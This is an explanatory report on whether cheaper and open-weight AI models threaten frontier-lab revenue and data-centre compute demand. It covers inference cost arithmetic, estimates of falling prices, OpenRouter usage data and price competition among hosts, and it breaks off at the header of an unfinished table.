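# Whether cheaper AI models could reduce demand for frontier models and data-centre compute

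## The market for AI models and the argument that cheap ones threaten it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that generate text and computer code on request. Since late 2022 a group of companies led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has built a fast-growing business selling access to them. Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of ability has fallen steeply. Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* (2026), an investment manager's review of the industry, estimates that the cost of running models fell by roughly 99 per cent in three years. Over the same period the largest technology companies have committed almost unprecedented sums to the data centres that run the models.

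Some investors and commentators think these trends must conflict. They predict that the companies selling the most capable models (the frontier labs) will lose revenue, and that the world will need less computing than the new data centres can supply. They often make these predictions together, but either could come true without the other.

### What is for sale

A lab makes a model through training, a very large computation that sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. The lab pays for training before the model earns any revenue. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, and its cost recurs with every request. Deloitte, in a forecast that Vontobel cites, expected inference to take about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023.

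Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about three-quarters of an English word, and labs charge by the million tokens. Businesses mostly buy access to models through an API, a connection over which their own software sends a request and receives the model's output. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how prices vary by type of token. Tokens that the model writes cost several times more than tokens that the customer sends, because the model computes its output one token after another but processes the input in a single pass. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for that too, so a hard question can cost far more than an easy one with an equally short answer. Sellers deeply discount text that recurs across requests, such as a standing set of instructions, because they can store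 the results of processing it and reuse them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable on sale at a given time. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* counted Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 among them. The labs that make frontier models also sell smaller, cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash line. These models are all closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer or its licensed partners. An open-weight model (often called "open-source") is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with suitable hardware, run.

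That difference in access changes how companies compete. Demirer and colleagues found that by December 2025 the marketplace OpenRouter had listed 434 open-weight models from 75 developers, against 217 closed models from ten. Fourteen of the open-weight models had at least ten sellers each, while only Google sold access to its Gemini models. Hosts that run identical weights can compete only on price, speed and reliability. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of equal measured ability.

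An open-weight model can also be a frontier model, or close to one, because "open-weight" describes access and "frontier" describes ability. Axios judged that Kimi K3, an open-weight release from the Chinese lab Moonshot, rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. The level of ability that counts as frontier also changes over time. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens. According to Vontobel, open-weight models now offer comparable ability for well under a dollar.

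### Who pays whom

Vontobel describes the AI industry as a stack of five layers: user, application, lab, cloud and silicon. For example, a firm might pay a monthly fee for an assistant that helps its programmers write code. The company that makes the assistant keeps part of the fee and spends part on tokens from a model lab, since each programmer's request triggers one or more API calls. The lab spends part of this revenue on GPU-hours from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI processor). The cloud company has bought its processors from a chipmaker, usually Nvidia.

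The assistant's maker charges the same fee however many tokens the programmers use, so each easy request it sends to a cheaper model adds to its profit.

The cash also moves in a different order from the one just described. The chipmaker is paid before the processors have earned anything, and the data-centre owner then has to recover the outlay from several years of rent. If users end up paying less than expected, the owner may not recover the cost of the hardware, while the chipmaker is affected only when the next round of orders is smaller. For now, profits are concentrated at the chipmaker. Vontobel notes that a leading chipmaker earns gross margins well above the historical norm for semiconductors, while most labs report operating losses on revenues of billions of dollars. Users also benefit, though their gain doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

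Some companies operate in more than one layer. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and sells applications built on it. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which trains its models on Amazon's cloud. If such a company loses revenue in one business, it may gain it back in another.

If a model is open-weight, the assistant's maker can pay a hosting company, such as Together AI or Fireworks, that has downloaded the weights and runs them on processors it owns or rents. The lab that trained the model may receive nothing from that sale, but the owner of the processors still gets paid.

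### The argument in steps

Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, sets out the pessimists' reasoning before disputing their conclusion. Models, on this view, are interchangeable goods. Competition drives the price of such goods down to the cost of making them, and better engineering drives that cost towards zero. Spelled out as a chain that runs all the way to the data centre, the argument has five steps:

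1. A given level of ability gets cheaper every year. Vontobel cites an estimate by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz of about tenfold a year.
2. Cheap models come close to the best. Nicolas, relying on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, puts the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones in 2026.
3. Most buyers switch, because most of their work does not need the best model.
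4. The extra usage that low prices encourage does not make up for the lower prices.
5. Labs and data-centre owners therefore earn less than they planned, and part of the investment never pays for itself.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1, and even Nicolas, who defends the labs, fully accepts it. Vontobel points out that the gap in step 2 appears wider on private benchmarks, whose questions the models cannot have memorised, than on public ones.

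The argument depends heavily on step 3. One AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries and leave perhaps 5 per cent to OpenAI or Anthropic. That is a guess about the number of queries. If the remaining 5 per cent are the long, difficult jobs, they could account for a large share of the money, and the labs might do quite well from them.

Step 4 depends on how much usage grows when prices fall. If the average price a buyer pays falls by 90 per cent, usage has to grow tenfold to keep total spending the same. Whether it grows that much is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for a single customer, a single lab and the whole market.

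Step 5 is easy for the pessimist to establish because it only requires "less than they planned". If a lab forecasts that its sales will triple and they only double, a data centre financed on that forecast would still be in trouble.

The last step also combines two claims, one about lab revenue and one about demand for computing. A lab's revenue depends on how many tokens it sells and at what price, while demand for computing depends on how many tokens everybody uses and how much computation each one takes. The two can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical case, a company buys a billion tokens a month from a frontier lab at $5 per million and pays $5,000. It then moves all its work to an open-weight model at $0.50 per million and, because tokens are cheaper, uses three times as many. Its monthly bill falls to $1,500, and the frontier lab earns nothing from it. But if each token on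 the new model takes half as much computation, the company's demand for computing rises by 50%.

Conversely, if a lab halves the computation needed to produce each token, keeps its price and sells the same number of tokens, its revenue stays the same but its need for processors halves.

A data-centre owner's revenue is the number of GPU-hours it rents out multiplied by the hourly rent. Vontobel argues that as long as processors and electricity are scarce, that scarcity sets the price of inference, and cheap models hurt the sellers of undistinguished models but not the owners of capacity. If supply catches up, the same free weights would let every cloud company undercut its competitors, and rents would fall. A data-centre owner's revenue therefore depends on how much its competitors build as well as on how many tokens people want.

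Demand for frontier models and demand for data-centre compute are linked through the labs' finances. Labs rent a great deal of capacity to train models and serve customers, and a lab that loses its revenue will struggle to keep paying for it. However, other tenants could take over the space.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

The first major test of the argument came when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Nicolas notes that R1 ranked second among the 105 models Epoch AI was tracking, at a fraction of its rivals' price.

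Press coverage focused on a training cost of under $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it published in December 2024 and then used to build R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It stated in the report that this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the purchase of the processors and the further training that turned V3 into R1. Because of these exclusions, a fair estimate for one run was a poor guide to what a competitor would have to spend to develop a similar model.

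On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, which Nicolas, citing Bloomberg, describes as the largest one-day loss by any company. Investors apparently reasoned that if a lab could train a model close to the frontier for a few million dollars, the labs had ordered far too many chips. They went from the first two steps of the argument directly to lower demand for computing, without considering how much more people would use cheap models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares, so investors had little choice about which companies to sell. They were also reacting to a training cost, which is a poor guide to future demand for inference.

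Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, answered on the social network X: "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that the use of AI would soar. The paradox, a nineteenth-century observation about coal, is that people may use more of a resource in total after they learn to use it efficiently. Nadella had a stake in the prediction, as Microsoft was among the biggest builders of data centres.

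Google's planned capital expenditure reached about $180 billion to $190 billion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is more than three times the roughly $52 billion that its parent, Alphabet, spent in 2024. The increase refutes the idea that one startling gain in efficiency would make companies stop building. It is much weaker evidence against the full argument, because capital expenditure reflects what companies expect to earn, and would look the same at this stage if they were overbuilding.

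### OpenRouter and what its figures cover

Much of the public evidence on who uses which model comes from OpenRouter, an aggregator. It lets developers send requests to hundreds of models, open and closed, from dozens of sellers through a single connection. Its software can pick the cheapest or fastest seller of a given model and switch to another if one fails. OpenRouter charges 5.5 per cent on the credits that users buy, or 5 per cent of the equivalent price when they bring their own account with a lab. Economists and journalists rely heavily on its data because it publishes the number of tokens each model handles, which the big labs do not do for their own models.

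The aggregator's customers are unusual. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mainly app developers, disproportionately young companies and start-ups. Programming made up nearly half of recent token use in 2025, and role-play about 15 per cent. An aggregator also attracts people who want to compare and switch models. A bank that has settled on Claude can buy it from Anthropic or its existing cloud provider, in which case it won't appear in the data. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Demirer and colleagues could observe a broader mix of firms, more than half of firms used only one model in any given month.

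Researchers at Andreessen Horowitz, working with OpenRouter, view the data more favourably. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic in *State of AI*, and in the longer version of that study, Aubakirova and colleagues (2026) call this traffic a representative cross-section. That may well be right for developers who shop around, but the description by Demirer and colleagues is safer to use for companies in general.

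OpenRouter is no longer small by token volume. In late 2025, by Aubakirova and Midha's figures, it handled a little over 1 trillion tokens a day, compared with about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API alone. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports 790 trillion tokens for October 2026, or about 25 trillion a day. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026) reports 210 trillion for the week to 22 November, or about 30 trillion a day.

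Google's API handles even more traffic. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. OpenRouter handles only part of the traffic, even for open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that Fireworks told its customers it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone. Lambert calls all existing measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise". The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who tracks OpenRouter's rankings, wrote in June 2026 that open models were still only a fraction of all inference.

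Token counts can also mislead within the platform. Accounts that OpenRouter classes as agentic, where automated programs send most of the requests, accounted for 76 per cent of its tokens in October 2026, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. These programs process text much faster than human users can, so a few heavy customers can push a cheap model up the rankings. Using OpenRouter's charts for that month, Nicolas found that closed models supplied about three in ten paid tokens but accounted for 72 per cent of spending, so open models can lead in tokens while closed models lead in revenue.

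OpenRouter accounts for a small share of the market by spending. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimated OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. OpenRouter charges fees of 5 to 5.5 per cent, which implies that customers were spending around $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion a year through it. Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the stock-market filing that Nicolas cites.

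## How the computing cost of a given ability falls

Who loses from a fall in price depends on why the price fell. If a lab merely cuts its markup (the ratio of a token's price to the cost of computing it), each answer takes as much computing as before. Only a gain in efficiency reduces the computing a data centre does for each answer.

### What one output token costs

To generate each token, a processor has to read a model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out the cost of both steps.

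To produce a token, a model does one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, meaning each parameter used for that token. A model with 70 billion active parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token. An Nvidia H100 processor can in principle do 2,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so at that speed each token would take less than a tenth of a millisecond.

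Reading the model's weights from memory takes much longer than calculating with them. The processor has to read them again for every token because its fast internal memory holds only a small fraction of them. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the same 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 billion bytes, and an H100 reads about 3.3 trillion bytes a second. With a single user, the processor therefore spends about 21 milliseconds reading for every token, and its arithmetic units are almost idle.

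Hosts get round this by serving many requests together, in a batch. The processor reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch, so the requests share the cost of reading, though each still needs its own arithmetic. A processor can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower job sets the pace:

*GPU-seconds per token = the larger of [bytes of weights ÷ (bytes read per second × requests in the batch)] and [2 × active parameters ÷ operations per second]*

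A token's cost in dollars is the processor time it takes multiplied by the processor's hourly rent. Erdil assumed a rent of $2 an hour for an H100.

Erdil also assumed that real workloads reach about 70 per cent of the H100's advertised arithmetic speed and 75 per cent of its reading speed. On those figures, reading and arithmetic take equally long for a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) when the batch holds about 283 requests. Each added request costs almost nothing until the batch reaches that size, after which each one adds its full share of arithmetic and the cost per token stops falling. A busy host can therefore run a model far more cheaply than a host with the same hardware but few customers.

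The formula covers short conversations. In long ones, the processor also has to read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token, each time the model writes a new token. A token at the end of a long document therefore takes more work than one at the start of a chat. Batching does not spread this work across requests, because each request has its own cache.

### A dense model and a mixture of experts

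A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) counts this as an 18-fold saving in computation per token.

Suppose a host runs DeepSeek-V3 beside an imaginary dense model of the same total size, both in 8-bit numbers, on H100s that it rents at $2 an hour. Erdil's formula then gives these costs per million output tokens:

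| Requests in the batch | Dense model (671 billion active) | Mixture of experts (37 billion active) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $151 | $8.30 |
| 283 | $0.53 | $0.53 |
| 5,130 | $0.53 | $0.03 |

With a single request, the dense model is far more expensive to run, because the processors must read all 671 billion bytes to produce one token, while the mixture of experts needs only 37 billion. With 283 requests, however, the two models cost the same to run, because different requests use different experts and the processors have to read nearly all of them. The 18-fold saving returns only when the batch reaches thousands of requests and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

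Erdil's full model gives much higher costs than three cents because it includes the time that processors spend passing data to one another and assumes that customers pay extra for speed, which pushes hosts towards smaller batches. It estimates the cost per million tokens at $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3 and $1.31 for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. DeepSeek-V3 costs only 16 per cent less, although it needs about an eleventh of the arithmetic. It also generates tokens nearly twice as fast, at 116 a second against 61.

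Market prices are fairly consistent with this. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared what different hosts charged for the same open-weight models. For dense models, the lowest price rose steadily with size, from $0.03 per million tokens for 8 billion parameters to $0.20 for 70 billion and $0.90 for 405 billion. Mixture-of-experts models mostly cost as much as a dense model whose size fell between their active and total parameter counts, often closer to the total.

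Any one list price is a poor guide to cost, though. MIRI found that hosts charged from $0.20 to $2.90 for the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Even the lowest price may not reflect the cost, because some hosts may sell at a loss to win customers.

### Where the savings come from

Most of the techniques that make inference cheaper reduce one of the quantities in Erdil's formula. Quantisation, the use of lower-precision numbers, reduces two. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the number of bytes the processor has to read, and an H100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. The rounding can make the answers worse. Some hosts serve rounded versions of open-weight models, so two companies selling the same model may be offering slightly different versions of it.

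Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by reducing how often it must read its weights. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass, keeping those before the first one that fails. The acceptance rule guarantees that the text has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone. Reading the weights takes most of the time, so checking four tokens takes little longer than writing one. Erdil found that large models typically accept 70 to 90 per cent of the drafted tokens. At 80 per cent, the method roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B for the same cost per token. Hosts that don't use it will struggle to compete with those that do.

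DeepSeek-V3 also reads less data from memory because it compresses its KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens. The compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic in the attention step, in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile when the processor would otherwise be waiting for memory.

Caching, the reuse of stored results for repeated input, can greatly reduce what a customer pays. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, OpenAI charged $1.75 per million input tokens for GPT-5.2 and $0.175 per million for cached input. If a coding program sends the same 100,000 tokens of code with each of 50 requests, that input costs $8.75 without caching. It costs about $1.03 if the host processes the code once and reuses the stored results for the other 49 requests.

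In distillation, a lab has a large model write out many worked solutions and then trains a smaller one to imitate them. The small model learns from the large model's reasoning instead of having to discover it by trial and error. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites distillation as a leading example of how small models come to match earlier, larger ones. Because the large model has to be built first, distillation mainly reduces the computing needed for existing abilities.

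A lab can also get the same ability from a smaller model by training it for longer. For any training budget, one model size gives the best result, which researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 DeepMind model. A lab that trains a smaller model than this on more text uses extra computation in training but saves a little on every request afterwards. If it expects billions of requests, the savings far exceed the extra training computation. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models shrank by roughly half every 15 months relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size.

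Finally, a model can reach its answer in fewer tokens. Early reasoning models wrote unnecessarily long reasoning, and labs have since trained models to be more concise. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The price per token doesn't reflect this saving.

### Savings in training

Training is a one-off cost, so cheaper training does not reduce the cost of each request unless the new method also produces a smaller model. Cheaper training lowers prices mostly through competition, because another lab can afford to build a model of the same ability and charge less for it.

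A few changes produced some of the largest savings. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the Transformer as a major source of these savings. This design, used in today's language models, replaced the older LSTM in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows with the amount of computation. Another gain came in 2022, when researchers corrected a mistaken rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of text it trains on.

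Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the overall rate. Individual benchmarks are too short-lived for this, since models soon score close to 100 per cent on them. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability. They assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

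*ability = k × log(training computation) + b*

Here *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta used one recipe for each generation, and it averages 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about six, so after one year a lab could reach the same level of ability with about a sixth of the training computation.

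The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues get about fourfold if they use only the Llama 2 models to find *k* and about twentyfold if they use only Llama 3.1, and their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. They also left out distilled models, because the training computation of a distilled model doesn't include the computation used to train its teacher.

Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given ability falls depend as much on the definition used as on the data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models that reached a given level of ability with less training computation than any earlier model. It finds that the computation needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. An earlier paper by Ho and others had found only about a threefold yearly fall for 2012 to 2023. A commenter on the LessWrong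 version of the post agreed that threefold was too low for followers catching up, but thought the new figure too high, partly because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to benchmarks. Followers can be expected to improve efficiency faster than leaders because they know the goal is reachable and can learn from the leaders' published methods and outputs.

### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

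*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of what an answer will cost a buyer next year, which these training estimates don't show. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, publishes only current prices, so the researchers recovered old copies of its pages from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They used the lowest price offered for each model. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). The researchers multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running each model through each test.

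They then removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a sensible buyer would ignore it. To the remaining best buys they fitted this equation:

*log(cost of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time*

The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near its ends, where gaining a few points is harder. *c* is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost for models with the same score. The table shows *c* as the factor by which cost fell each year, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

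| Benchmark | All best buys | Open-weight best buys | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. To separate the causes, they assume that competition among hosts keeps the prices of open-weight models close to cost, so a fall in those prices should reflect better technology and not lower markups. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year. Dividing that out leaves a factor of about three, which they attribute to algorithms, a term they use broadly to include better data, distillation and mixtures of experts. They attribute the rest to competition,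 which reduced the markups on closed models. On the table's figures, the effect of competition is about 1.2-fold a year for science questions and 2.5-fold for mathematics.

This split means that lab revenue and demand for computing can change at different rates. In mathematics, the price of achieving a fixed score fell nearly twelvefold a year, while the computation required fell only about threefold. Cheap hardware and thin markups lower the customer's bill without reducing the number of operations a data centre performs. If the whole market followed this pattern, labs would have to sell twelve times as much work of a given difficulty each year to keep their revenue from it level, but usage would only have to triple to keep the amount of computation steady.

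The threefold estimate depends on markups for open-weight models having stayed the same. If hosts were also cutting their markups, competition caused some of the fall attributed to better algorithms. The estimate also covers only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of reaching a given science score fell by just 1.2 times a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would produce. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the makers of the other models were aiming at something else, such as speed or abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. That is plausible, but buyers who choose models carelessly will save much less.

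The averages also cover a wide range of rates. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on the science questions, cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band but only 1.7-fold in the bottom band. The latter is barely more than the gain from hardware, so there seems to be little further saving to be made on the simplest abilities. The steep falls come in abilities that were recently at the frontier. In mathematics, a model that cost ten cents to run through the test could match the score that a one-dollar model had achieved about three months earlier.

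This is awkward for the labs, which charge most for their newest abilities. They have to earn any premium on a new level of performance quickly. The cost of running the best model available at any given time, however, has been rising.

### Why other estimates are higher

Epoch AI had earlier published a much faster rate of decline. It tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a given level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on the science questions. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, assuming three input tokens for every output token. By December 2024 Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scored higher and cost $0.12. Across six benchmarks and various levels of performance, prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50.

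Gundlach and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. One is that Epoch AI compared prices per token, while newer models use more tokens. Epoch AI anticipated this and left out reasoning models, which use the most. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the test. In the trend where the two measures differed most, the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the test fell 200-fold. Even that twofold error is far too small to reduce a 50-fold annual fall to a 5-fold one.

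They also suggest that the earlier study covered the unusually rapid first years of a new technology. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives that study's window as April 2023 to March 2025, which starts a year before theirs. But the steepest falls in Epoch AI's data came after January 2024. When it dropped everything before that date, the median fall grew from 50-fold to 200-fold, so the early years can't have pushed its estimate up.

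Their remaining explanation, that they had far more data, is more convincing. Epoch AI's study used 36 distinct prices and accepted trend lines with as few as four points. One unusually cheap model at the end of such a line can greatly change its slope.

The choice of method probably matters even more. Epoch AI's lines usually start with the first model to reach a given level, often a frontier model at its launch price, and follow the steep decline from there. Gundlach and colleagues pool easy and hard levels of performance into a single rate, and the slow decline at the easy levels lowers that rate. For their top band alone, they get 31-fold, much closer to Epoch AI's median.

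More recent work supports this reading. Ruiloba Portilla counted the tokens used as well as their price, and still found that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The calculation followed the cheapest model above each score threshold, as Epoch AI's had, and was very sensitive to outliers. The weighted average was an absurd 32,000-fold a year, because one threshold started from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was expensive per token and used many tokens. Without that threshold, the average was 27-fold.

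In February 2026 Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the fall in cost to "very roughly" a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and described its earlier estimate as less than ideal evidence. For the market as a whole, 5 to 10 is the safer range, and the tenfold rule of thumb from Andreessen Horowitz is at the top of it. For an ability that was at the frontier a few months ago, a yearly fall of 30-fold or more is quite believable.

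Even at the lower rate, a fivefold fall each year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $2,000 in two years. But the rate may slow. Epoch AI thinks models below a certain size are probably too small to handle long, varied tasks, however well a lab distils them.

### Equal scores and equal usefulness

All of these estimates make the doubtful assumption that two models with the same score are worth the same to a buyer. Developers may train on benchmark questions by accident, or choose their training data with a benchmark in mind. Epoch AI thinks the second practice became more common after the start of 2024, when prices seemed to fall fastest. It also thinks heavily distilled models are more brittle and that their benchmark scores overstate their ability. If so, the estimates overstate the fall, because some cheaper models match older ones on benchmarks but do worse in actual use.

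Two models may also perform equally well on one kind of task and very differently on another. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, while letting each reason for longer. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier benchmark. A buyer who saw only the tau2-bench results would think the smaller model was better value. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern between labs, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better on software repairs than their general ability predicted and worse on a test involving images.

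Prices have also fallen on tests that few developers are likely to have trained for, such as WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems for which models write code and revise it after feedback. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports that GPT-4's score on WeirdML once cost about $0.60 and that Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, could match it for $0.0014. Halving every two months is a 64-fold drop each year. Such a fast decline on an unusual test makes it unlikely that tuning to famous benchmarks explains most of the fall in prices, though it may well explain some.

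The price per token can make a model look cheaper or more expensive to use than it is. A reasoning model may be cheap per token but expensive to use because it writes so many tokens. The reverse happened on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get 27 per cent of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Each of those tokens cost more, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole job cost about a third as much.

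Price lists are even less useful for tracking whole classes of model. Du sorted models into three tiers by price and found that prices in the cheapest tier halved about every 13 months, while flagship prices showed hardly any trend. But Du counted a model as a flagship only if it cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so any model whose price fell below that dropped out of the group. The sorting partly explains the flat trend, and the price of matching last year's flagship could still have fallen steeply.

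The evidence is weakest for paid work. Of the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues used, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to what programmers pay for, but they had only 13 best-buy observations for it. Their central estimate is that the price fell almost fivefold a year, but the confidence interval includes no fall at all.

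## How competition from open-weight models lowers prices

Efficiency gains make answers cheaper to compute, but customers benefit only if the seller would otherwise lose the sale to a cheaper competitor. Companies that host an open-weight model always face that risk, because anyone with suitable processors can sell the same product. A closed lab competes only with products about as good as its own.

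### Many hosts, one model

Suppose a company charges $2 per million tokens for an open-weight model that costs it $0.50 to run. A second host downloads the same weights, charges $1.80 and takes the customers who care about price. The first then cuts its price to $1.60. Each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above its own computing cost, so the price ends up near $0.50. If one host can run the model for $0.40, perhaps because it has enough customers to fill larger batches, it can charge just under $0.50 and keep the difference. The cost of training the model doesn't affect the price, because the hosts usually owe the developer nothing.

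The licensed sellers of a closed model do not undercut one another like this. Demirer and colleagues found almost no difference between the prices that different companies charged for the same closed model, and they attribute this to contracts that require uniform pricing. A customer can choose which cloud provider to buy Claude from, for example, but will pay about the same price at each.

The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and most of the new hosts served open-weight models. Some of these models had more than 20 hosts, but 137 had only one and 32 had two, so the competition is concentrated on the popular ones. Most closed models had a single seller, while 30 had two, usually OpenAI and Microsoft.

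Prices changed much more often where hosts competed. In a given week, 5.5 per cent of prices for open-weight models changed, compared with 1.8 per cent for closed models. Weighted by tokens sold, the figures were 10.5 and 0.9 per cent. At those rates, the price of a typical open-weight token changes about every ten weeks, and the price of a typical closed token changes about every two years, which is longer than most models stay popular.

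Hosts of the same open-weight model still charged different prices, although simple theory predicts that they would converge on one. For some models, the standard deviation of hosts' prices was as high as 1.7 times the average. Speed explains part of the variation. Faster hosts charged more, and about 14 per cent of them generated tokens over five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. Buyers also seem less attentive to price than the theory assumes. When a host cut its price by 1 per cent, it sold only about 1.1 per cent more tokens, a very weak response for an identical product. Customers who look for the cheapest adequate host will probably pay close to computing cost, while others may pay several times as much.

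### The discount at equal ability

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks. They controlled for each model's age, its developer, the length of text it accepts and whether it writes out its reasoning. Being open-weight lowered the natural logarithm of the price per million input tokens by about 2, which means that an open-weight model cost about 13 per cent as much as a closed model with the same score, a discount of 87 per cent. With fewer controls the discount was 91 per cent, so the usual summary of "about 90 per cent" is fair.

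Buyers evidently do not regard the two kinds of model as equal, or few would have bought the closed ones at those prices. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index misses real differences in ability, or that buyers value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries and poorer customer support. Their comparison also uses the price per token, not the cost of a finished job.

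The discount shrinks near the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model in September three index points behind the closed leader, at 60 per cent of its price. It also found an open-weight model two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5, at 30 per cent of the price. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, so it has no obvious reason to understate the discount. The discount may shrink partly because developers sometimes sell access to a model before they publish its weights, and until then no rival can host it.

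An open-weight model can also lower the bills of customers who never use it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have "anchored" what Chinese sellers charge since early 2025, even for users who did not switch. A seller will lower its prices if it believes its customers might otherwise leave. DeepSeek-V3 made that easy to believe because it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price.

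### What a lead is worth

The most that a closed lab can charge is the price of the best alternative plus whatever its own model is worth to the customer beyond that alternative. Take a hypothetical coding job that is worth $10 to the customer if it succeeds. The frontier model succeeds 80 per cent of the time and costs the lab $0.30 in computing for each attempt. The best open-weight model costs the customer $0.10 per attempt. As the open-weight model improves, the lab's highest possible price falls:

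| Open-weight model's success rate | Extra value of the frontier model | Most the lab can charge | Markup over computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
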